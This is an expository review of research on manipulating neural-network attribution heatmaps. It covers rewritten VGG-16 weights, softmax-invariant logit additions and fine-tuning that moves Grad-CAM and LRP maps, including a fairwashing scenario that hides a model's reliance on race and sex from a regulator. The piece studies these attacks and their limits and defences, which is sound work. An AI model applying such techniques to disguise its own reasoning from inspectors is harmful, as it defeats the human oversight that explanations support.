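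Without a correction, the smiley would upset the classification. After a pooling step that shrinks the feature maps, VGG-16 passes them to a fully connected layer, where each unit $m$ computes a weighted sum $r_m$ of all the cells plus a bias. Viering and colleagues gave every connection from the smiley the same large weight $w$. If the smiley's cells add up to $s$ after pooling, this raises every unit's sum by $ws$, so they lowered every bias by the same amount:

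$$r_m^{\text{new}}=r_m+ws-ws=r_m$$

The later layers receive exactly what they received before, and every logit stays the same for every image.

Grad-CAM misses the cancellation because the derivative of a constant, such as a bias, is zero. The method weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score over the map's $Z$ cells. For the smiley, with $n$ cells left after pooling, the weight is

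$$\alpha^c_{513}=\frac{wn}{Z}\sum_m\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial r_m}.$$

A large $w$ makes this weight large, and Grad-CAM multiplies it by the smiley's cells, which are also large. The other 512 terms in the sum keep their old values and become invisible once the software scales the map. The sum over $m$ must be positive, since the ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM would otherwise erase the smiley.

For example, suppose each feature map has two cells, the original map is $(2,\ 0)$, and the added one is $(0,\ 100)$. The original network's score is the sum of the original cells, which is 2. The rewritten network adds 10 times the sum of the added cells and subtracts 1,000, so its score is also 2. Grad-CAM weights the two maps by 1 and 10, so the heatmap changes from $(2,\ 0)$ to $(2,\ 1000)$, or $(0.002,\ 1)$ on a scale from 0 to 1.

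The accuracy of VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set was 0.71592 before the change and 0.71594 after it, a difference of one image in 50,000. The logits changed by at most 0.00454, which Viering and colleagues traced to rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. They computed the heatmap of the most probable class for each image and scaled it to a maximum of 1. Its distance from the target, measured by absolute differences, was only 0.01079 for a smiley and 0.00513 for a uniform grey target.

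The weight $\alpha^c_{513}$ measures how much the score would rise if the smiley became brighter. No change to the photograph can make the smiley brighter, but Grad-CAM still gives it a large weight. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad differentiate with respect to the pixels, so their maps are the same before and after the network is modified.

Viering and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM therefore violates implementation invariance. They add that Grad-CAM is not "broken" for normally trained networks, but they consider the rewritten network a valid model that ought to have a valid explanation. They think Grad-CAM relies on unknown assumptions about a network's weights and architecture, which ordinary training might violate by accident, though they give no example of this happening. Their network is also easy to recognise because its architecture contains an extra component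 and its heatmap is the same for every photograph.

### One function added to every logit

The plain gradient fails under a different construction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to the logit of every class. Softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}=P_c(x)$$

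Adding the same differentiable function $g$ to every class logit leaves all softmax probabilities unchanged on every input, including off-manifold ones, but changes the gradient of the logit $S_c$ from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c+\nabla g$. Adding the linear function $g(x)=(v-\nabla S_c(x_0))\cdot x$ makes the gradient at an image $x_0$ equal to any chosen map $v$.

In an extreme example, two small models sort images of two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, into two classes. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Model A has the logits $3x_1$ and $x_1$, which differ by $2x_1$, so it decides by pixel 1. Model B has the logits $4x_2$ and $0$, which differ by $4x_2$, so it decides by pixel 2. We then add $-3x_1+5x_2$ to both logits of A, and $x_2$ to both logits of B.

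| Model | Class-1 logit | Class-2 logit | Gradient of class-1 logit | Gradient of logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3x_1$ | $x_1$ | $(3,\ 0)$ | $(2,\ 0)$ |
| B | $4x_2$ | $0$ | $(0,\ 4)$ | $(0,\ 4)$ |
| A after the addition | $5x_2$ | $-2x_1+5x_2$ | $(0,\ 5)$ | $(2,\ 0)$ |
| B after the addition | $5x_2$ | $x_2$ | $(0,\ 5)$ | $(0,\ 4)$ |

Both models now have the class-1 gradient $(0,\ 5)$, which highlights only pixel 2. This is the right pixel for model B but the wrong one for model A, whose probabilities still depend on pixel 1 alone. The gradients of the logit difference have not changed and still differ between the models.

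The problem extends beyond gradients. The class-1 logit is now $5x_2$ in both models, so Integrated Gradients, occlusion and any other method that uses only this logit must give them identical maps for every image. The wrong map would even pass a deletion test if the tester recorded the logit. For the image $(0.2,\ 0.9)$, blacking out pixel 2 lowers the class-1 logit from 4.5 to 0 in both models, and blacking out pixel 1 does nothing. Recording the probability gives the correct result, since only blacking out pixel 1 lowers it in model A and only blacking out pixel 2 lowers it in model B. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests record probabilities or accuracy rather than logits.

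Whether the example violates implementation invariance depends on what counts as the output. If the output is the logits, the original and altered versions of model A are different functions and may have different maps. If it is the probabilities, they are the same function, and the logit gradient violates implementation invariance, which the plain gradient was supposed to satisfy. The second reading fits training better, since the usual loss function depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

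Classifiers built with PyTorch, a popular programming library, nevertheless usually leave out the softmax step, as Wang and Wang point out in *Why Not Other Classes?*. Explanation tools such as Captum then often apply Integrated Gradients to the logits, even though its inventors proposed it for probabilities. Using logits is still standard in recent theory: Sarpong and Commey define the function to be explained as the logit of a single class.

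### The same addition in a full-size network

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried the construction on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. They took the activations $A^k_{00}$ in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer, added them up across all channels $k$, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit:

$$t=10\sum_kA^k_{00}$$

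They then computed Grad-CAM maps at the last convolutional layer. In the original network, the map for "soccer ball" highlighted the ball. In the altered network, the logit map highlighted the upper left corner instead. It highlighted the same corner for the class "maze" in the same photograph and for a photograph of a dog. The probability maps did not change. They show a few example images and report no similarity scores, but the algebra guarantees that the probabilities and their maps stay the same.

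The highlight is less certain to appear in the same place in other software. The standard Grad-CAM formula averages the gradient over all $Z$ cells, so the addition raises every channel's weight by $10/Z$. This adds a multiple of the total activation, $\sum_kA^k$, to the map, and that total may not be largest in the corner. A variant that multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell would put the highlight exactly in the corner. With either formula, the addition distorts the logit maps of all classes in the same way.

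Further training would not repair the network, because the probabilities do not depend on $t$ and so changing $t$ would not lower the loss. Lerma and Lucas show that the altered VGG19 would end up with the same weights as the original if both were trained from scratch with the same initial weights. They think a similar distortion could conceivably arise unintentionally.

They also distinguish this effect from what happens when a network relies on an irrelevant clue, such as a watermark that appears in many training photographs of horses. A heatmap that highlights the watermark looks wrong but correctly reveals a fault in the network. The altered VGG19 has no such fault, but its heatmap is wrong.

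### Explaining probabilities or logit differences

The remedy is to explain an output that the added function cannot change. One choice is the probability. Differentiating softmax gives

$$\nabla P_c=P_c\sum_{k\ne c}P_k\,(\nabla S_c-\nabla S_k),$$

which contains only differences between logit gradients, so $\nabla g$ cancels. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that Grad-CAM maps obey the same formula if the final ReLU is left out. The map of a probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's own logit map and those of its rivals.

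Switching from a logit map to a probability map also matters for networks that nobody has altered. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Cai found that the logit map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals, while the probability map highlighted only the cat. Wang and Wang used a photograph of a black-footed albatross that a network had classified as a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 0.221 for the albatross and 0.731 for the fulmar. They blurred the areas that each albatross map scored negatively, which should have raised the albatross's probability. It fell to 0.013 with the logit map and rose to 0.835 with the probability map. Most of the bird counted in favour of both species, so the logit map could not show what separated them.

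In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiments with their own code. On nine ImageNet networks, they changed each pixel slightly in the direction given by the gradient. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, while following the probability gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. They also fine-tuned VGG-16 to recognise bird species and selected photographs where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. They then blurred everything except the areas with positive Grad-CAM scores for one of the two most probable species, and measured that species' share of the pair's combined probability.

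| Species explained | Share before blurring | After blurring, logit map | After blurring, probability map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most probable | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

Masking with black or with the average colour gave similar results. The test measures probabilities, so it favours maps of probabilities, but the probabilities also determine the classification. Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, which they attribute to missing details about how Wang and Wang drew them.

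Explaining probabilities has a drawback when the network is nearly certain, because the gradient can become very small. At the image $(0.2,\ 0.9)$, the gradient of the class-1 probability is $(0.48,\ 0)$ for model A and $(0,\ 0.10)$ for model B. Model B's logit difference is twice as sensitive to its pixel as model A's is to its own, but model B's probability is already 0.97 and can rise little further. In a photograph of an axolotl, ResNet-18 gave the correct class a probability above $1-10^{-15}$, and Cai found that the probability map no longer highlighted the animal. Stretching every map to the full range of brightness can compensate for a small gradient, but not for one too small to compute reliably.

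Cai's solution is to explain the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. This makes the axolotl visible in the heatmap again, but the sum has the same weakness as the logit it includes. For the altered model A at the same image, the gradient of this sum is $(0.8,\ 5)$, so the irrelevant pixel dominates again. The added function does not affect the logarithm of the probability on its own, which Lerma and Lucas suggest as a third option in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). However, the gradient of this logarithm still contains the factor $1-P_c$, so it also shrinks as the network becomes certain.

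Logit differences do not shrink in this way, but with more than two classes there is a choice of what to subtract. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) compare three options: the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, and a smooth average dominated by the largest. The same function added to every logit cancels in all three. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, they recommend the mean because it gives less noisy maps than the other two and the same maps as Grad-CAM on ordinary networks. Eriksson and colleagues likewise found maps based on the mean extremely similar to ordinary logit maps. Like ordinary logit maps, however, these maps can still highlight features that the class shares with its closest competing class.

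Wang and Wang instead weight each rival by its probability among the rivals:

$$\nabla S_c-\sum_{k\ne c}\frac{P_k}{1-P_c}\,\nabla S_k$$

This is the probability gradient without the factor $P_c(1-P_c)$. It keeps the same pattern and does not fade merely because the network is certain.

None of these outputs removes the smiley from VGG-16's heatmap. Viering and colleagues cancelled its effect before the logits, so the logits never changed. The gradient of a logit difference with respect to the smiley's cells still contains the large weight $w$ and is generally not zero. Piland and colleagues report that their method with the mean also resists networks fine-tuned to show misleading heatmaps. They partly explain this by claiming that inflating a single logit does not change the differences between logits. This is incorrect, because the differences stay the same only if all the logits rise by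 the same amount.

Probability gradients can also be changed if the probabilities can change slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret add a rapidly oscillating term, $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss, which for a given class is the negative logarithm of its probability. The loss changes by at most $\varepsilon$, but its slope with respect to each pixel can change by as much as $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the slope can change by 10. The protection therefore covers only networks with exactly equal probabilities.

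Researchers also disagree about which methods should use probabilities and which should use logits. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but make an exception for Grad-CAM because of its vanishing gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite pattern, with Grad-CAM and its relatives performing better on probabilities and methods like Integrated Gradients performing better on logits.

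### Why ordinary gradients look meaningful

If a logit gradient can show anything, it is puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks often highlight the object in the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that they do so because the logits also contain a rough model of what images look like. A classifier only has to estimate $p(c\mid x)$, the probability of a class given an image. A generative model estimates $p(x\mid c)$, how likely an image is among all images of a class. Suppose that the exponential of each logit is proportional to the joint density of image and class:

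$$p(x,c)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Bayes' rule then gives $p(c\mid x)=e^{S_c(x)}/\sum_ke^{S_k(x)}$, which is exactly softmax. Any softmax classifier can therefore be read as containing a density model, whether or not that model is accurate. The gradient of the logit equals the gradient of $\log p(x\mid c)$, known as the score, and shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class.

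This reading also explains what the added function does. Rearranging the definition of softmax gives

$$\nabla S_c=\nabla\log P_c+\nabla\log\sum_ke^{S_k}.$$

The first term concerns the choice between classes. The second is the same for every class and describes how the overall density of images changes. Adding $g$ to every logit changes only the second term. For the altered model A at $(0.2,\ 0.9)$, the two terms are $(0.8,\ 0)$ and $(-0.8,\ 5)$, so nearly all of the displayed gradient is unrelated to the classification. When a network gives one class almost all the probability, the first term is usually small, and the logit gradient consists mostly of the second.

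Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradient maps become more meaningful as this implicit density comes closer to the true distribution of images. They tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer ResNet. To improve the density model, they added a score-matching term to the training loss. Score matching makes the model's score resemble that of the data. The true score is unknown, but up to a constant the mismatch equals

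$$\mathbb E\Big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2S_c(x)+\tfrac12\lVert\nabla S_c(x)\rVert^2\Big],$$

which requires only the training images. The first term adds up the logit's second derivatives and the other measures the size of its gradient. Making both small turns the training images into peaks of the logit. Computing the second derivatives directly is slow, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated them from the change in the logit when they added a little noise to the image.

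They trained a third network to do the opposite, raising the second derivatives up to a limit, and called this anti-score-matching. They trained a fourth with a penalty on gradient size. To check the density models, they started from random inputs, followed each network's logit gradients uphill to generate images of a given class, and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised that class.

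| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty produced smoother ones. The loss of accuracy depends on the settings. With a weaker score-matching term, accuracy was 75.37% and the classifier recognised 85.64% of the generated images.

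Srinivas and Fleuret then tested the gradient maps by setting the lowest-scoring pixels to the image's average value and recording the accuracy. A good map gives its lowest scores to pixels the network can do without. The networks trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty did best, and the one trained with anti-score-matching did worst, as the hypothesis predicts. Networks trained in these ways may tolerate altered pixels better, so they also used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. The maps ranked in a similar order, and those from the networks trained with score matching and with the gradient penalty were better than the ordinary network's own maps at identifying pixels it could do without.

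This result supports the link between density and useful maps, but it also shows that a good map may reveal little about a particular network. A map computed from one network can do well on another if both rely on the same object in the photograph. That map would tell us about the images, but not how either network distinguishes similar classes.

The experiments do not settle why ordinary networks have meaningful gradients. Score matching also makes gradients smaller, so the better maps could come from smoothness rather than from an accurate density model. The network trained with a gradient penalty, which is not designed to produce an accurate density model, was better at generating recognisable images than the main score-matching network. The ordinary network also gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, while an accurate density model would do the opposite. Srinivas and Fleuret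 leave open why ordinary training would align the implicit density with the data, and suggest that the training algorithm itself may keep gradients small.

A later study, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), weakened the hypothesis for standard networks and refined it for robust ones, which are trained to tolerate small changes to their inputs. It compared input gradients with scores from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The gradients of robust networks resembled those scores, but the gradients of standard networks looked quite different.

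They attribute the resemblance to how a network responds to changes that move an input off the data manifold. They prove that, for very small random changes, a network is insensitive to off-manifold directions to exactly the extent that its gradient lies along the manifold. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes, ordinary networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to changes along the manifold. Moderate robust training reversed this and made the gradients more like the diffusion scores. With too much robust training, the networks also stopped responding to meaningful changes, and both accuracy and the resemblance fell.

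Srinivas and colleagues also changed the account of what a good gradient shows. An ideal classifier needs to model only the parts of an image that carry information about the class, which they call the signal. They prove that the gradient of its probabilities is zero on the remaining parts, the distractor. To test this, they added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. The theory does not prove that robust training must have this effect, and the diffusion scores are only a substitute for the gradients of an ideal classifier, which nobody can compute for real photographs.

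## ImageNet classifiers fine-tuned to move their heatmaps

Ordinary training can also move a heatmap, without any algebra. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three pretrained ImageNet classifiers, continuing their training from the existing weights. The new objective rewarded misleading heatmaps as well as correct classifications. Each network kept its architecture, so an inspector would find no extra component like the smiley filter in VGG-16.

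They imagined a developer who has to convince a regulator that an income-prediction model does not rely on race or sex. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers on the Adult income dataset, and its LRP map gave high scores to both features. They then fine-tuned the network with a penalty on those two scores. Accuracy stayed essentially the same, but the map no longer revealed the bias. A regulator who had neither the original network nor the training data would have nothing to compare the new map with.

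### A penalty on the heatmap

The training objective for the weights $w$ has two parts:

$$\mathcal L(w)=\mathcal L_C(w)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_F(w)$$

$\mathcal L_C$ is the usual classification loss on the ImageNet training images. $\mathcal L_F$ measures how far the heatmaps are from the ones the manipulator wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Because a heatmap is computed from the model's weights, the software can calculate how each weight affects it, just as it does for the prediction. Every training step adjusts the weights to lower the combined loss.

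Heo and colleagues tried four aims. For three of them, the penalty on an image uses the heatmap $h(w)$ of the correct class, which has $d$ cells, and the original weights $w_0$:

| Aim | Penalty for one image |
|---|---|
| Highlight a fixed frame | $\frac1d\sum_j\big(h_j(w)-m_j\big)^2$ |
| Suppress the original top cells | $\sum_{j\in P}\lvert h_j(w)\rvert$ |
| Shift the centre of mass | $-\lVert C(h(w))-C(h(w_0))\rVert_1$ |

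The target $m$ is 1 in a frame along the image's border and 0 in the middle. Each side of the frame is a seventh as wide as the image, so the frame covers just under half of the area. $P$ is the set of cells that scored highest in the original network's map, and $C$ is the average position of the cells, weighted by their scores.

Suppose a map is a strip of four cells with the scores $(0,\ 1,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, and the frame consists of the two end cells. If fine-tuning changes the map to $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$, the frame penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.01, and the score of the cell that originally ranked highest falls from 1 to 0.1. The centre of mass hardly moves, from position 2.33 to 2.5, because the high scores are now at both ends. Shifting the centre of mass further would require moving the scores to one side.

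The fourth aim was to swap the maps of two classes, African elephant and fire truck:

$$\frac{1}{2d}\Big(\lVert h_{\text{eleph}}(w)-h_{\text{truck}}(w_0)\rVert_2^2+\lVert h_{\text{truck}}(w)-h_{\text{eleph}}(w_0)\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

For this they made 1,300 composite images, each a two-by-two grid of two elephant photographs and two fire truck photographs. They varied the positions so that the network could not learn to highlight fixed locations. They used 1,100 composites for training and 200 for testing.

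They fine-tuned each network against either Grad-CAM or LRP. They stopped LRP at the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and at the last block of the other two networks, because maps at that depth were easier to manipulate than pixel-level maps. Gradient maps at the same depth were too noisy to train on, but they used them to test whether the manipulation carried over to another method.

### One frame for three architectures

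Heo and colleagues fine-tuned three networks with different architectures to highlight the border of the image whatever the photograph showed. VGG19 is a plain stack of layers, ResNet50 has skip connections, and DenseNet121 connects each layer in a block to all the later ones. For a photograph of a streetcar, the fine-tuned networks' maps highlighted the border. When the researchers continued LRP down to the pixels, the objects in the photographs received low or negative scores.

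They measured success by counting how many maps came close enough to the aim on 10,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set, none of them used in training. For the frame, the mean squared error from the target had to be at most 0.2. A map with the same score everywhere cannot get below about 0.25, so a blank map does not count. The centre of mass had to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal. For a swap, the new elephant map's rank correlation with the old fire truck map had to exceed its rank correlation with the old elephant map by at least 0.5. They chose these thresholds by looking at how the maps changed during training.

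| Aim | Method fooled | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the frame | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Highlight the frame | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Suppress the original top cells | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Suppress the original top cells | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Shift the centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Shift the centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
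| Swap, elephant map | Grad-CAM | 1.0% | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Swap, elephant map | LRP | 94.5% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Swap, fire truck map | Grad-CAM | 70.0% | 87.5% | 0.0% |
| Swap, fire truck map | LRP | 95.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM maps for three different architectures came to highlight the same frame on most photographs. This does not quite establish that the maps were the same, because the success rate is based on each map's error from the frame, not from another network's map. Two maps that each have an error of 0.2 from the frame could have an error of up to 0.8 from each other. A careful reader would also be suspicious of a frame that appeared on every photograph. Suppressing the top cells or shifting the centre of mass is harder to notice, because the new map still varies from image to image, but neither makes the networks' maps agree.

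Swapping worked best on VGG19 with LRP, where the elephant map typically gave positive scores to the fire trucks and negative scores to the elephants. With Grad-CAM on the same network, the fire truck map moved in 70% of the composites, but the elephant map moved in only 1%. On DenseNet121, swapping failed almost completely, although Heo and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of $\lambda=15$, the largest in any of their experiments. They suspect the failure is linked to the network's complexity, but add that their threshold may have been too strict, since some of the DenseNet121 maps did change visibly.

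### The cost in accuracy

Heo and colleagues report that top-1 accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about 1 point. Across the networks, the loss of top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.2 points, for ResNet50 with the swap and Grad-CAM, to 3.1 points, for ResNet50 with the frame and LRP. Fine-tuning ResNet50 to make Grad-CAM highlight the frame succeeded on 97.3% of photographs and reduced top-1 accuracy from 76.1% to 74.2%.

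This is a weaker result than the smiley network's, whose logits stayed the same apart from rounding. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) defines model manipulation as changing a model's weights while keeping its output nearly the same for every input. Similar accuracy does not guarantee this, because two equally accurate networks can classify different photographs correctly. Heo and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the original and fine-tuned networks gave the same answer.

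Heo and colleagues checked whether the swap had reduced accuracy on the two classes involved, using the 50 validation photographs of each. Top-5 accuracy mostly stayed similar. The exception was VGG19 with LRP, the most successful swap, where accuracy on fire trucks fell from 94% to 78%, a difference of eight photographs. They consider the differences small given the number of photographs.

### From one attribution method to another

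Fine-tuning a network against one attribution method sometimes changed its other maps too. The success rates for the frame show how unevenly this happened:

| Fine-tuned against | Map tested | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Grad-CAM | 0.8% | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| LRP | Gradient | 66.8% | 81.1% | 88.2% |
| Grad-CAM | LRP | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.1% |

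Fooling LRP generally affected the other methods more than fooling Grad-CAM did. On DenseNet121, fine-tuning against LRP moved the gradient map to the frame far more often than it moved the LRP map. But Heo and colleagues give no success rate for the original DenseNet121, so it is unclear how many of its gradient maps already met the threshold before fine-tuning. The swap also changed an untargeted map more often than the targeted one. On ResNet50, fine-tuning against LRP swapped the elephant's LRP map in 34.0% of composites and its Grad-CAM map in 90.5%.

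Heo and colleagues note that all three methods use gradients in some form, which would explain why the effect carries over but not why it is so lopsided. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) describes attacks on the weights as generalising to all the methods it considers. An attacker may be able to target any of these methods, but a single round of fine-tuning often left the other maps unchanged. Comparing Grad-CAM with LRP could therefore often have revealed the manipulation. However, the training objective also allows a manipulator to penalise several kinds of map at once.

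SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. When Heo and colleagues fine-tuned VGG19 to move its gradient map to the frame, the SmoothGrad map looked clearly wrong only after the network had lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy. SmoothGrad averages gradients around an input, so the fine-tuning has to change them across a whole neighbourhood rather than at one point.

Adding random noise to the weights of a ResNet50 fine-tuned with LRP did not undo the manipulation. The noise did not expose it either, because accuracy fell at about the same rate as in the original network. Robust training also failed to prevent manipulation. Heo and colleagues moved the Grad-CAM highlights of a robustly trained ResNet50 to the frame, and the network kept its accuracy and the robustness it had gained.

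### Whether the reasoning moved with the heatmap

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a network, so it might also change which parts of the image the network uses. If it does, the new heatmap could be accurate. This objection doesn't apply to the rewritten VGG-16, because its logits were unchanged.

Heo and colleagues addressed the objection with a deletion test on DenseNet121, which they had fine-tuned to suppress the top cells of its Grad-CAM maps. They used the area over the perturbation curve, which averages the fall in the output, $D(k)$, as the number of deleted regions rises to $L$:

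$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}D(k)$$

They deleted regions from 10,000 validation photographs in three orders: by the original network's map, by the fine-tuned network's map, and at random. They then ran both networks on the altered photographs.

Deleting parts of the image in the order given by the original heatmap produced almost identical output curves for the two networks. Deleting them in the order given by the new heatmap lowered both networks' output more slowly than random deletion did. The paper concludes that the fine-tuned network still relied on much the same parts of the image as before and that its new heatmap was wrong.

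The matching curves are the main evidence. The below-random result adds little, because fine-tuning had pushed the original top cells down the ranking, so the new ranking was bound to do badly if the network still depended on those cells. But the matching curves don't rule out some change in reasoning. Srinivas and Fleuret found that one network's map can identify the pixels another network needs. Two networks could have similar curves even if one recognized an elephant by its outline and the other by the texture of its skin.

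The off-manifold problem of deletion tests applies here too. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) measured its effect on a harder version of MNIST, in which a large digit appears at a random place on a coloured background with small distracting digits and patches of noise. Covering only the parts irrelevant to the label still changed an ordinary network's class probabilities by a total of 0.107 on average. In Heo and colleagues' test, both networks received the same kind of damaged image, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

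The larger limitation is that the test covered only one architecture, one attribution method and one of the four aims. It supports the claim that DenseNet121 went on using the top cells of its Grad-CAM maps after they disappeared from the maps. The test does not cover the frame, but the accuracy in that case is some evidence that the network still used the middle of the photographs, since a ResNet50 that had stopped using it would be unlikely to classify 74.2% of them correctly.

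Accuracy is less reassuring for the swap, because the classification loss used only ordinary ImageNet photographs and the heatmap penalty used only the composites. The training objective did nothing to preserve the network's response to composites. Fire trucks may have come to raise the elephant score on those images. If so, the swapped map would be correct for the composites, even though the network still recognised elephants in ordinary photographs.

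Bhalla and colleagues repeated the manipulation in a setting that largely avoids this uncertainty. They trained ResNet18 networks on the harder MNIST images with a penalty that made the input gradient highlight the top left corner. These networks were as accurate as those trained without the penalty. Only the large digit determines the label, so an accurate network has to use it, even if its heatmap highlights the corner.

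For a digit made up of N pixels, Bhalla and colleagues took the N highest-scoring pixels in the map. They scored the map by dividing the number of pixels in both the digit and this selection by the number in at least one of them. A perfect map scores 1.

| Attribution method | Ordinary training | With the gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 |
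| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 |

The gradient maps were already poor, but after the manipulation they missed the digit almost entirely. Grad-CAM also went wrong, although the manipulation did not target it. This is better evidence than the deletion test that a heatmap can move away from what a network uses, but it does not establish whether the networks relied on the same strokes of the digit as before. The SmoothGrad result also shows that a network can sometimes be trained to mislead it without losing much accuracy, at least on a simpler task than ImageNet.

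### Changing the heatmap to change the behaviour

The objection cannot be dismissed in general, because other researchers have used almost the same penalty to change what a network relies on. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them instead of sliding filters across it. These networks often relied on the background, for instance classifying a lemon on grass as a golf ball. To correct this, they fine-tuned the networks to produce heatmaps close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere. Their penalty was the frame penalty with the object's outline in place of the frame, except that it gave more weight to errors on the background.

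The fine-tuning used only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 classes, and included a loss term that kept the network confident in its predictions. Without such a term, the heatmaps improved but accuracy fell sharply. With it, average top-1 accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet but rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. One would expect these gains if the networks had really come to rely less on the background.

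A penalty on the heatmap can change the map alone or the behaviour along with it, and the training objective does not determine which. In Chefer and colleagues' case, using the object helps with classification, so the network can satisfy both parts of the objective by relying on it more. A frame around the image is much less useful for classification, so training is more likely to move the map without changing the network's reasoning. Heo and colleagues suggest that the map can move alone because many decision boundaries classify the same images almost equally well but have very different gradients, an idea that *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) developed into a proof.

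### Vision transformers and other kinds of explanation

Vision transformers can also produce misleading maps without any penalty. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) studied patch decoding, which applies the network's final classification step to each patch separately and plots the resulting class scores. People expect the patches that show an elephant to score highest for "elephant". In a standard ViT-B/16 transformer, the object's patches scored higher on average than the background in 98.4% of images. In another ViT-B/16, trained with a different optimisation procedure, they did so in only 6.4%, although both models classified accurately.

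They also prove that a one-layer toy transformer can have either kind of map while computing exactly the same logits. A number $\alpha$ in its weights controls how the patches represent the image. With $\alpha>0$ the object's patches score higher on average, and with $\alpha\le-1$ the background's do. The rest of the network compensates, so the training loss is the same in both cases. Patch decoding, like Grad-CAM, depends on the network's internal values, so its maps can change when the output does not. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) redirected similar patch maps in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by altering the images instead of the weights.

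Heo and colleagues' approach also works on explanations other than heatmaps. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) targeted feature visualizations, the images that activate a given unit most strongly, which researchers use to guess what the unit detects. The objective had the same two parts, except that the first kept the network's outputs close to the original network's rather than to the correct labels. Fine-tuning a layer of AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, gave most of its feature maps the same top images, so the visualizations no longer showed how the feature maps differed. Circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers isolate to explain how a unit works, mostly changed little under this attack, but a penalty aimed at the circuits changed them too.

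*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) makes some progress on defence with a method for calculating an upper limit on how far a gradient-based explanation can move when an attacker changes the inputs or weights within given bounds. Training can also include this limit, and on six datasets this was the only training method that produced networks with such guarantees. The guarantee covers only weight changes within the bounds, so it does not protect against a developer who is free to fine-tune the network further.

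## The proof that another classifier can match the predictions and show a chosen heatmap

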